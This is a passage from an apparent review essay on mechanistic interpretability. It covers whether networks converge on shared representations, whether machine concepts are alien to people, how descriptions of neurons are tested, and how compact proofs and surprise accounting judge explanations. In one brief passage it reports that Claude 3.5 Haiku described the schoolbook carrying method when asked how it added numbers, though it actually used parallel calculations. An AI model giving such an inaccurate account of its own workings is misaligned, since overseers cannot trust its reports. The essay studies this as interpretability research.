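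You and colleagues then gave less credit for a shared neighbour or link if the models disagreed about its length. At an intermediate setting, where a 10% mismatch in length reduces the credit to about 0.39, the scores fell to 39.2% of their original level for neighbours and 34.9% for links. At a stricter setting, where a 1% mismatch has nearly the same effect, they fell to 5.8% and 5.5%. The upward trend with capability also flattened, which is more informative than the lower scores because such a strict requirement was bound to reduce them.

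In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested whether the agreement extends to fine detail. With only 1,024 pictures, a car may have the same nearest neighbour in two models because the collection contains few other vehicles. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour in the vision model can be a car in the same pose, while the nearest in the language model is a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues searched among 15 million items, agreement on the 10 nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

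*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues in reply that this collapse is at least partly an effect of scale. Finding the 10 nearest items among millions is a much finer test than finding them among a thousand, so some decline doesn't mean that the models share less. This is right, and Koepke and colleagues also found stable agreement when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, at 1% of its size. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still agreed strongly when the researchers enlarged the collection in the same way. The harder test therefore can't fully explain the collapse, and vision and language models do seem to arrange fine details differently.

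More detailed captions closed only part of the gap. In tests on ImageNet photographs, the benefit of longer captions levelled off at 100–250 words. With captions of that length, vision and language models agreed 83–92% as much as vision models agreed with each other on a measure that mostly reflects broad differences between pictures. The figure was only 51–58% on a measure that ranks all pairs of pictures by similarity.

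Koepke and colleagues also compared 55 language models to check whether the original trend had continued. When they measured capability by reasoning and knowledge tests, agreement with vision models levelled off for recent language models. The trend partly continued on two measures of ordinary language prediction and common sense. Support for Huh and colleagues' prediction is therefore mixed, but the test held the vision models fixed, and training larger vision models as well might change the result.

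Similarity can also arise without learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that randomly initialised models were more similar than trained ones. The paper attributes much of the similarity to the models' common design. Among trained models, agreement was strongest on problems the models failed to solve, and it was concentrated in layers that process the input rather than those that determine the answer. These results weaken the inference from similar activations to a shared understanding of the world. They don't conflict with other researchers' finding that agreement rises with capability, since the comparisons are different.

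### Linear structure from predicting the next word

A theory of training can sometimes derive the form of a component without any claim about convergence. Language models calculate their predictions in a way that favours fixed directions. Let $\mathbf{x}(s)$ be the last layer's activations for a text $s$, and let $\mathbf{u}_w$ be the list of weights that the model uses to score a possible next word $w$. The usual formula for turning scores into probabilities implies

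$$\log\frac{P(w \mid s)}{P(w' \mid s)} = (\mathbf{u}_w - \mathbf{u}_{w'})\cdot \mathbf{x}(s).$$

The left side is the log odds of one word over another. The right side is a score along a direction, so the log odds between any two words are linear in the model's last activations.

Now suppose we change one property of a text, such as whether its subject is a man or a woman, and that this changes the log odds of each pair of words by a fixed amount, whatever the rest of the text. Let $\mathbf{d}$ be the resulting change in the activations. In an invented layer with two activations, let

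$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{she}} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{he}} = (2, 0), \qquad \mathbf{u}_{\text{they}} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{he}} = (1, 1).$$

If changing a man to a woman raises the log odds of "she" over "he" by 4 and those of "they" over "he" by 2, then $2d_1 = 4$ and $d_1 + d_2 = 2$. The only solution is $\mathbf{d} = (2, 0)$. Because the log odds change by these amounts in every text, the activations always change by $\mathbf{d}$, and the property therefore has a fixed direction.

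The same argument works for a layer of any size if the differences between the words' weights cover all its dimensions. It doesn't matter how the model was trained, as long as its predictions have the required pattern. Part of the question is therefore about language rather than networks, namely whether properties of a text change the log odds by fixed amounts. They probably do so only roughly. For example, changing a man to a woman should have less effect on the next pronoun if the text also mentions another man. Anyone who can read a model's probabilities could check this for a particular property by comparing pairs of texts.

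Reizinger and colleagues' theorem about classifiers has a more general conclusion and different assumptions, but it leaves the directions of the individual variables unknown. Both results apply only to the last layer, and neither depends on whether people understand the property. A pattern in text that nobody has a word for would get its own direction, as gender would, if it affected the log odds in the same regular way.

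### Compression and modularity

Another argument is that networks have limited capacity and need to perform many tasks, so training should favour parts that they can reuse. If pictures can have 10 colours, 10 shapes and 10 sizes, a network that recognised every combination separately would need 1,000 units, but one that recognised the three properties separately would need only 30. The second network could also recognise a large green triangle even if none appeared in training. If this argument is right, a network's parts should reflect independent properties of the world, which are often the ones people have words for.

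The argument is strongest when the same calculation is useful in many places. Goodfire found a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B, as we would expect if training rewards reuse. But this is a single example, and we can't infer from it how much of the model is modular.

Compression can also make parts harder to separate, as superposition does. And a modular system isn't necessarily readable. Web developers often shrink their code by removing spaces and replacing meaningful names with single letters. The functions are still separate and the program works as before, but the code is much harder for people to read. Training puts similar pressure on a network, since its layers need to pass information to one another and not to a person.

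The length of a network's description also depends on which behaviour the description has to preserve. If we only care whether the network names the right shape, we can ignore how it represents colour and get a much shorter description. So a network that is compressible for one purpose may not have a single set of modules that suits every purpose.

| Theory | What it assumes | What would follow | Checks on large models |
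|---|---|---|---|
| Natural latents | Two systems make the same predictions about two agreed parts of the world, and each has latents that account for everything the parts share | A natural latent in one system is a function of the other system's latents | Wentworth and Lorell give none, and their worked calculation is about coin flips |
| Platonic representation hypothesis | Different kinds of data reflect one reality, and greater capability pushes models towards the same model of it | Capable models would arrange the same items in the same way | Researchers have tested the conclusion and found mostly coarse agreement between vision and language models |
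| Linear structure from log odds | A property changes the log odds of each pair of words by a fixed amount in every text | The property has a fixed direction in the last layer | Possible for one property at a time, using the model's probabilities |
| Reizinger and colleagues' theorem | The data come from hidden variables of a suitable kind, and the classifier reaches the lowest possible loss | The last activations are a linear map of those variables | Indirect tests on image classifiers, using stand-ins for the hidden variables |
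| Compression and modularity | Tasks have subproblems in common, and training favours solutions that reuse parts | Some parts would do the same job across many tasks | Individual examples, such as the addition module in Llama 3.1 8B |

### Agreement between models and understanding by people

Even if every capable model learned the same components, people would still have to identify what those components represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that convergence alone can't settle this, because models may converge on the same spurious correlations. If ten image models all had a neuron that responded to cat faces and car fronts, the agreement would be good evidence that the neuron wasn't an accident of one training run, but it wouldn't show whether the neuron represented cats and cars or V shapes. The paper suggests looking at how models use their representations in particular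 tasks, which could help narrow the possibilities.

People could also share a component with a network without understanding it. Someone who catches a ball must have something in their brain that tracks its path, but most people couldn't describe how it works. People can also understand components that they don't have themselves. Few people add numbers by rotating points around a circle, but a page of trigonometry can explain a network that does. Evidence that networks resemble each other, or even that they resemble brains, is therefore only indirect evidence that people can understand the networks' components.

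Natural latents connect networks to people more directly, since the theorem applies to both. If a person and a network make the same predictions about the same parts of the world, and the person's concept is natural, then some function of the network's latents matches that concept. But the theorem requires equal predictions, and networks are often useful because they predict things that people can't. If a model predicts the shape of a protein or the next word of a text much better than any person, the guarantee doesn't cover whatever accounts for the difference, which is where alien concepts are most likely to be, if there are any.

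## Whether learned components can be conveyed to people

A network that predicts better than people do may rely on concepts that people don't have. This would be a serious problem for interpretability only if people couldn't learn those concepts. There are general arguments on both sides, and researchers have tested whether people can learn particular concepts from a machine.

### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

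Ayonrinde and Jaburi write $C_M$ for the concepts that a machine understands and $C_H$ for those that people understand. The machine's extra concepts form the set $C_M \setminus C_H$. People may come to understand some of these with effort, a translation or a good explanation. Alien concepts, $C_A$, are the ones people can never understand, so

$$C_A \subset C_M \setminus C_H .$$

The cosine in the circle network belongs to $C_M \setminus C_H$ for someone who has never studied trigonometry, but it isn't alien, because they could learn it. $C_H$ therefore has to mean the concepts people have now. If it included every concept they could learn, everything in $C_M \setminus C_H$ would be alien by definition.

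Ayonrinde and Jaburi also describe alien concepts as "effectively untranslatable" into human terms. This is a weaker condition, because people can sometimes learn a concept that nobody can define in terms they already know. Children, for instance, learn what "red" means from examples.

The Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that alien concepts matter little or not at all. It has two forms:

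- *Strong*: people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence that has implicit explanatory knowledge, within some explanatory complexity class.
- *Weak*: people can understand most of it.

An intelligence has implicit explanatory knowledge if its internal structure captures regularities in the world, which a list of memorised answers would not. An explanatory complexity class would be a group of intelligences that can understand and explain one another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the exact definition to future work. They offer no arguments that the principle is true, and they ask others to formalise and then prove it. But they think the field depends on its weak form, and that researchers should consider changing direction if someone disproves that form.

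Neither form is precise enough to test yet. The principle would be empty if two intelligences belonged to the same class whenever they could understand each other, because people could then understand everything in their own class by definition. "Most" also needs a measure. If people understand 95 of a network's 100 components, but the other five account for 60% of the variation in its output, then they understand most of the components but less than half of the behaviour.

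The field also depends on the principle less than Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest. A complete explanation of a network does require something like it, but a researcher who wants to find one harmful component and switch it off only needs to understand that component.

### Deutsch's argument that people can understand anything explicable

The principle is closely modelled on an idea from *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), by the physicist David Deutsch. A forum discussion, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, quotes the main passages. Deutsch is answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. One can set out the argument as four premises and a conclusion:

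1. A universal computer can simulate any physical process.
2. With pencil, paper and computers, people can carry out any computation, so they can make up for any shortage of speed or memory.
3. If people still couldn't understand something that another intelligence could, part of the world would be inexplicable.
4. The world is explicable.
5. Therefore, people can understand anything that can be explained.

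If the argument works, it applies to neural networks, since they are part of the world. The first premise is a bold claim about physics, which Quanta Magazine (2015) illustrates with computers that simulate supernovae and the formation of black holes. For a neural network, the claim is true without any assumption about physics, because the network is already a computer program.

The second premise is reasonable as a claim about calculation. One participant in the forum discussion objects that a universal computer has infinite memory and people don't, but another replies that people can create more memory as they need it, which seems right for any explanation of finite length. However, calculating something isn't the same as understanding it. A third participant points out that someone with an endless notebook could calculate a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, without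 being able to make sense of the result.

Deutsch doesn't claim that calculation is enough, so his argument relies heavily on the third premise. He compares the alternative to believing in the supernatural. But the philosopher Colin McGinn holds an alternative view that doesn't involve the supernatural. Vlerick and Boudry (2017) explain in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* that McGinn thinks consciousness has an entirely natural explanation that human minds can't grasp, just as dogs can't understand the properties of electrons, which are also natural.

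Deutsch could reply that people, unlike dogs, are universal explainers, so no other intelligence could be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. He thinks that humans made a single jump to universality, but he admits that he can explain little about the abilities that came with it. Whether people made such a jump is the point in dispute, so the third premise gives the conclusion little independent support.

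However, conveying a component to people requires less of them than Deutsch claims they can do. A universal explainer has to be able to create explanations, but a student only has to follow them. People often follow proofs they could never have discovered, so it might be possible to teach them a network's concept even if no person would ever have invented it.

### Understanding in principle and in practice

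Let $T(c)$ be the time that a person with the best possible aids needs to understand a concept $c$. If Deutsch is right, $T(c)$ is finite for every concept in a network. But interpretability is useful only if $T(c) \le B$ for the important concepts, where the budget $B$ is perhaps a few weeks or a career, and a finite $T(c)$ can easily exceed $B$.

A language model with a billion parameters performs roughly two billion additions and multiplications to predict one token. A person doing one per second without sleeping would work out the token in about 63 years, but might still have no idea why the model predicted it.

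At a minute each, a person could read descriptions of all 73,728 elements in Korznikov and colleagues' SAE for one layer in about 31 working weeks. But elements also interact, and there are 2.7 billion pairs of them. Spending a minute on each pair would take more than 5,000 years, even without breaks. Most pairs probably don't matter, but the reader would need a way to tell which ones do.

People can understand more by using tools and working together. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science*, point out that no scientist could model the climate with an unaided brain. They also argue that the scientific community understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, though probably no individual does. People can combine such aids in an unlimited number of ways, so Boudry and colleagues challenge anyone who claims that something is a permanent mystery to show that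 no combination would make it understandable.

This is a strong reply to anyone who is certain that alien concepts exist. It is less reassuring in practice, because some aids replace understanding instead of producing it. If a program inspects a network and prints "safe", its user has to trust the program and still doesn't understand the network. And if a thousand specialists each understand one part of a network, they might all miss that two of the parts are dangerous together.

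Boudry and colleagues also distinguish hard limits, where progress suddenly stops, from soft limits, where each advance takes more effort than the last. Soft limits seem much more likely for networks. Researchers would explain the easiest components first, spend longer on each of the remaining ones, and eventually stop when further explanations weren't worth the effort. They could leave much of the network unexplained without encountering an alien concept.

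### The argument from complexity

Some critics think modern networks are too complex for any explanation to be both short and accurate. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers), argue that researchers want an account of a huge model that is detailed yet brief enough for a person to work with. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they say, this might mean that the model was needlessly complex and could be made far smaller.

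A counting argument shows what is right about this. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are at most $2^{8{,}000}$ explanations of that length. A terabyte is $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits, so there are

$$2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

possible files of that size. Even if every explanation described a different file perfectly, almost every file would be left without one.

But training doesn't choose files at random, and a network can be much larger than the simplest account of what it does. For example, one sentence can describe the whole table of sums modulo 113. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves mention that models often keep much of their overall behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. This suggests that large models contain a lot of redundancy, which makes a model's size weaker evidence of how long its explanation must be.

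An explanation can also be longer than a paragraph and much shorter than a terabyte. If every element in the SAE for one layer had a description of 100 characters, the descriptions would fill about 7 megabytes, or several long books. Nobody could keep all of that in mind, but people use reference books of this size without memorising them. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could identify pedestrians in images, people would have solved the problem long ago. That is a good reason to doubt that a few rules explain a whole image model, but the model could still have thousands of parts that each have a short explanation.

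Their most convincing argument concerns edge cases. A short explanation leaves out exceptions, and a system's dangerous behaviour often occurs in unusual situations. They cite the psychologist Bob Rehder's observation that trying to explain things can lead learners to look for general patterns and overlook exceptions. If an explanation correctly predicted a model's behaviour for 99.9% of a million daily requests, it would still be wrong a thousand times a day. The weak form of Explanatory Optimism could be true by a measure such as the share of variation explained, even if people failed to understand the cases they worried about most.

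Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, that handled one task. Those parts performed worse when the task's format changed slightly, so the explanation was incomplete. In 2025, DeepMind gave SAEs lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Later findings, such as the general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B, weaken their claim that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent", but not their point about edge cases.

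The essay recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can adjust, for example, to make a model more honest. This approach also requires people to understand what the patterns represent. Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore argue only that researchers should look for components people can understand at a higher level than single neurons and circuits, not that networks have none.

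### Four reasons a person might not understand a component

When people fail to understand a component, there are several possible explanations, and only one of them would make the component's concept alien.

| Obstacle | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| People have no word for the concept | A shared outline of cat faces and car fronts, before anyone described it as a V shape | A new word, taught with examples |
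| The concept has too many parts | A blend of 400 simple properties, each with its own weight | Diagrams, software and division of labour |
| People can describe the concept but have no perceptual or practical grasp of it | A four-dimensional cube | Mathematics and practice |
| No person could understand the concept, whatever the teaching | None known | Nothing |

Boudry and colleagues use the example of a four-dimensional cube, or tesseract. Each corner of an ordinary cube has three coordinates that are either 0 or 1, so the cube has $2^3 = 8$ corners. A tesseract has four coordinates and therefore $2^4 = 16$ corners. Four edges meet at each corner, and every edge joins two corners, so there are $16 \times 4 / 2 = 32$ edges. Someone can follow this reasoning without being able to picture the shape. Boudry and colleagues call following the reasoning representational access and picturing the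 shape imaginative understanding.

Vlerick and Boudry use a similar distinction to criticise McGinn. They argue that his evidence is mainly that people find the relation between mind and brain bewildering, which shows at most that people lack an intuitive grasp of the right theory. People could still discover a true theory and use it. For example, physicists make extremely accurate predictions with quantum mechanics, although many of them find it hard to make sense of.

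Interpretability researchers could make McGinn's mistake too. Someone who looks at twenty inputs that activate a component and sees no pattern has learned little about whether the concept is alien. Feeling that one understands a component is equally weak evidence that one's explanation is correct. Vlerick and Boudry point out that people can fully grasp a false theory, such as Ptolemy's account of the planets.

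It is also hard to say what the fourth obstacle would be in a network. McGinn conjectures that people understand things by breaking them into simple elements that combine in lawlike ways, and he thinks this method fails for consciousness. It works for a neural network, at least at the lowest level, because every step is arithmetic. If nobody could understand a concept in a network, the reason would probably be that it had too many parts or that nobody could develop an intuition for it. There may be no sharp line between an alien concept and an extreme case of those two problems.

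### What chess grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The most direct evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, learned by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) looked for directions in its activations that distinguished lines of play its search preferred from weaker alternatives. They kept only concepts that were teachable and new. A concept was teachable if another network, after training on examples of it, chose AlphaZero's moves in new positions. It was new if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than games between people.

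Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and solved a set of new puzzles. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often on the new puzzles than on the first set.

This result is encouraging because the grandmasters learned from examples, without a verbal definition, so a concept can be taught even if it has no name. But four people is a very small sample. If the training had no effect and each player was equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would improve about 6% of the time. The players might also have improved because they practiced with unusual puzzles, regardless of the concept being taught. Comparing them with grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero moves would show whether the concept or the practice was responsible.

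Schut and colleagues filtered out concepts that another network couldn't learn from examples, which may have removed the ones hardest for people to learn. The students were also some of the best chess players in the world. So the study is evidence that experts can learn some new concepts from a machine, but it doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts they could learn.

Science may offer a more useful test than chess. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that AI systems have become better at predicting DNA and protein sequences, but that the patterns involved are often hard for people to understand. He thinks recent papers show that interpretability can help. A biologist who learned such a pattern could use it to predict the result of a new experiment. A correct prediction would be better evidence than agreement with the model about sequences it had already analysed.

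### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue for inventing words where people lack them, both for human concepts that people want machines to learn and for machine concepts that people need to learn.

Researchers can add a word to a language model by training only a new embedding for it, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In demonstrations, one new word let users control the length of the model's answers, and another produced more varied answers. This shows that a model can learn a precise meaning for a word without being retrained. But people already understood length and variety, so the demonstrations mostly show people teaching concepts to a model, whereas conveying learned components requires people to learn concepts from the model.

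A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), comes closer. The researchers trained new words for concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers, then asked the model what the words meant. To check a definition, they substituted it for the new word in a prompt and measured whether it had the same effect on the model's answers.

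Some definitions contained what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, which are words that people would see as unrelated to the concept but that have a similar effect on the model. A definition that works on a model may therefore still be useless to people. The check can't detect this because it only measures whether the model responds correctly to the definition.

A new word also needs a lesson to go with it. Suppose a teacher wants someone to identify one concept from a list of 73,728. Each yes-or-no example can at best halve the number of possibilities, and

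$$\log_2 73{,}728 \approx 16.2,$$

so 17 well-chosen examples would be enough. This calculation assumes that the right concept is already on the learner's list. If the learner can't form the concept at all, more examples won't help. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that every finite mind has a built-in structure that limits the thoughts it can have. If he is right, some concepts may never be on anyone's list, but nobody knows whether networks use any of them.

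### Testing whether a description predicts activity

Researchers convey most components to people through short descriptions or sets of examples. They can test a description or set of examples by checking whether it helps someone predict when the component will be active.

Zimmermann and colleagues ran a large test of this kind in 2023 on neurons in image models. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly. A neuron's score was the share of participants who chose correctly, so guessing would give about 50%.

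Such a test needs many answers for each neuron. If ten participants guess, at least eight will be right about 5.5% of the time, so around 55 of 1,000 meaningless neurons would reach 80%. The test by Zimmermann and colleagues cost $12,000. Klindt and colleagues therefore tried to replace the participants with an automatic measure of how similar two images look. Its agreement with human choices reached at most 0.71, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it matched people well only in the earlier layers. Later layers usually contain a network's more abstract concepts, for which human judgement would be hardest to replace.

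The automatic test also became harder when the new images activated the neuron less strongly. This is a general problem with explanations based on the strongest examples. A neuron may respond most to pictures of dogs' faces, for example, and more weakly to many things unrelated to dogs. A person who saw only the strongest examples would describe the neuron too simply.

For language models, researchers usually automate both the description and the test. Bills and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, and then to predict each neuron's activity from its description. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) found that even the descriptions with the highest scores made many errors, and found little or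 no evidence that the neurons had the causal effects their descriptions implied.

Part of the difficulty is that most components are rarely active. Suppose that a component is active for 100 of 10,000 sentences. A description predicts activity for 60 sentences and is right about 54 of them:

| Measure | This description | "It is never active" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all 10,000 sentences classified correctly | 99.5% | 99.0% |
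| Share of its predictions of activity that are right | 90% | It makes none |
| Share of the component's activity that it finds | 54% | 0% |

A useless description scores extremely well on the first measure. The second shows that the real description is usually right when it predicts activity, but only the third shows that it misses nearly half of the component's activity. If the 54 sentences are also the ones with the strongest activity, someone who looks only at the top examples will think the description is perfect.

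Descriptions can also fail on new kinds of text. Hendrycks and Hiscott recount a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron and saw a convincing pattern. When they used a different collection of text, the neuron responded most to other kinds of sentences. A description should therefore work on data from a different source as well as on new examples from the same source.

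These results describe old models. Newer tools seem to find meanings for many more neurons, as in Cammarata's recent work on the same model, GPT-2 XL. Part of the improvement may come from language models that write better descriptions, although he also used a different standard. Even with better descriptions, it is unclear what the scores measure, because SAE directions from random networks can also score well.

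An automatic score also shows whether a description would help people understand a component only if the language model is a good substitute for a human reader. A language model may predict a component's activity well from a description that would mean little to a person, as the machine-only synonyms suggest. It could also fail where a person would succeed, for example if the pattern is visual. The most relevant experiment would test whether people who have read a description predict the component's activity on unfamiliar data better than people who haven't.

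### Representations that nobody has put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026) study verbalizable representations, which are those that can be put into words. These should be among the easiest to convey, but a model's own words may not describe what it does. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added two-digit numbers using several parallel calculations. When they asked the model how it had done a sum, it instead described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying.

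People may be able to understand a representation that a model can't put into words. The model may use it only for internal calculations that never affect what it can report. People also have many abilities they can't explain. Native English speakers put "big" before "red" in "big red car", and few of them could state the rule, but a linguist can. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite Michael Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell" as a reason to doubt that people could explain a network step by step. It is a better reason to doubt that a network could explain itself, because someone who studies a system from outside may be able to describe what the system can't.

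When a representation is hard to put into words, researchers can teach it in other ways. They could let people adjust a component and watch the output change, show them examples in an informative order, or draw the activations as a shape. People who could then predict the component's effects in new situations would understand it in a useful sense, even if they could not define it.

Such an experiment can prove that a concept isn't alien if people learn it, but failure wouldn't prove that it is, because a better lesson might work. Researchers may also underestimate how many concepts might be alien if they mostly study representations that are easy to put into words. To estimate what share of a network people can understand, researchers would have to choose components without first checking whether anyone can describe them, give people a fixed amount of time and help, and report failures as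 well as successes.

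## Explanations judged without a human reader

Testing whether people understand a component is slow, and the result depends on who takes part. Some researchers instead ask whether an explanation helps a computer prove or estimate something about the network, which drops the conveyance requirement. Others accept any explanation that people can use to predict or steer a network, which weakens the existence requirement.

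### Short proofs of a network's accuracy

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal, Chan and colleagues judged explanations by the proofs they make possible. Each proof establishes a lower bound on a network's accuracy, for example that it gets at least 90% of its answers right. A better explanation gives a shorter proof, a tighter bound (one closer to the true accuracy), or both.

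*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that supported the work, describes the two extremes in proving a network's accuracy. Checking every possible input gives the exact accuracy but makes the longest proof. A proof that the network is at least 0% accurate is very short but useless. To do better, a proof has to use some structure in the network.

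The circle network for addition modulo 7 has such structure. The correct answer always scores 1 and no other candidate scores more than 0.623, so a single comparison covers all 49 sums. A trained network would follow this pattern only roughly. Suppose it still gets every sum right, but its scores can be off by up to 0.3 when the first number is 6 and by up to 0.05 otherwise.

| What the proof uses | Number of checks | Accuracy it guarantees |
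|---|---|---|
| One limit on the error, for all sums | 1 | 0% |
| A separate limit for each first number | 7 | 86% (42 of 49 sums) |
| The network's answer to every sum | 49 | 100% |

With an error of up to 0.3, the correct answer could score as little as 0.7 and a wrong one as much as 0.923, so a single limit can't guarantee that the correct answer scores highest for any sum. Separate limits do guarantee it for the 42 sums that don't start with 6, because the correct answer then scores at least 0.95 and a wrong one at most 0.673. The errors might never combine in the worst possible way, but a proof has to cover that case.

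Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing proofs on 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of a few numbers. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was noise with no apparent structure, because its worst-case effects accumulated.

Under this standard, a proof that relies on a false claim about the weights is invalid, however plausible the claim sounds. But two valid proofs could still divide the same network into different parts, and a proof about accuracy can leave out any component that doesn't affect accuracy.

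### The dispute over group operations

Compact proofs have already helped with one disagreement. In mathematics, a group is a collection of reversible operations in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single operation in the collection. The 120 ways of rearranging five cards form a group, and researchers have trained small networks to work out which rearrangement results from doing any two in a row.

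Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded in 2023 that networks trained on groups turn each operation $a$ into a matrix $\rho(a)$, a square grid of numbers. The networks then multiply the matrices for the two inputs and score each candidate answer $c$ by

$$\operatorname{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\right),$$

where the trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. The score is highest for the right answer, because the three matrices then cancel out. For addition modulo $p$, the matrices are rotations and this score is exactly twice the circle network's.

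In 2024, Stander, Yu, Fan and Biderman examined networks trained to combine rearrangements and described a different algorithm. It uses sets of rearrangements called cosets, such as the 24 that move the first card to third place. If one rearrangement moves the first card to third place and the next moves the third card to fifth, the combination moves the first card to fifth. A network can use facts like this to rule out wrong answers until only the right one is left.

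Both teams had experimental evidence for their accounts. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross (2024) found structure that both accounts had missed, and tested explanations by turning them into proofs. For rearrangements of five cards, their own explanation gave a proof that ran about three times as fast as checking all 14,400 pairs. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they had trained. They couldn't get a useful bound on accuracy from the earlier explanations alone without doing as much work as checking every pair.

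This is good evidence that the newer explanation is more complete, but it doesn't show that the earlier ones were false. A true description can be useless in a proof if it leaves too much of the network out, because the proof must allow for the worst that the unexplained part could do. It is also unclear what went wrong with the other 55% of networks. They might work differently, or the proof's allowances for error might be too generous.

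### Heuristic explanations

ARC doubts that proofs can ever work for large networks. A proof has to allow for every way the parts could interact, including interactions that don't matter in practice. It is also hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although treating the digits as random gives that answer immediately.

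A heuristic explanation gives a best guess by assuming that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out. Suppose one neuron detects curves and passes the result to another. A proof about the second neuron would have to rule out a third that cancels the signal, but a heuristic explanation can assume that there isn't one until someone finds it. ARC's heuristic explanation of the network that finds the largest number gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds. However, a heuristic estimate isn't guaranteed to be right, and new evidence can overturn it.

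ARC measures the quality of these explanations by surprise accounting, which adds two quantities:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

The first term counts the free choices in the explanation, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation. Both are in bits, and a lower total is better.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed two halves of the circuit, and a final OR gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

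| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates also follow a pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each TRUE output is as surprising as the result of a fair coin flip, which is 1 bit, so the 256 outputs total 256 bits. Stating that the final gate is OR takes 1 bit, since it could have been AND. An OR gate gives TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so each output now carries $\log_2(1/0.75) \approx 0.415$ bits of surprise.

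The NOT gates follow a pattern across 15 pairs of matching connections in the two halves. In the first layer, exactly one connection in each pair has a NOT gate, and in later layers either both do or neither does. This pattern takes 15 bits to specify and makes the two halves tend to disagree. Their correlation is −1 at the first layer and shrinks by half at each step, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. The chance of TRUE therefore rises from 0.75 to 0.78125.

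Finally, wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. This takes 7 bits to note for all seven pairs, and it implies that one half always computes the opposite of the other. One of them must be true, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE and no surprise remains. The best explanation here is also a proof, although it need not be in general.

Under this scheme, a lookup table can be a good explanation, but only if no other explanation takes fewer bits. The table of 49 random answers from the comparison with the circle network would qualify. The bit counts aren't entirely objective, though. Counting the OR gate as 1 bit assumes that AND was equally likely, and someone with a different list of possible gates would get a different number, much as the length of a description depends on vocabulary.

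Surprise accounting also doesn't provide a way to find the explanation. In the example, the pattern of NOT gates lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit, but the last step wouldn't work without it. An automatic search that kept only large improvements would miss the solution.

### Competing with random samples

By 2025 ARC had a more practical test of an explanation, which was whether it helps to estimate a network's average behaviour. The motivation for ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) is to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. The usual method is to run the model on random inputs and count, but this takes far too long if catastrophes are rare.

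Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then $10^{-18}$, so observing it would take roughly $10^{18}$ samples. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million samples altogether, and multiply the results.

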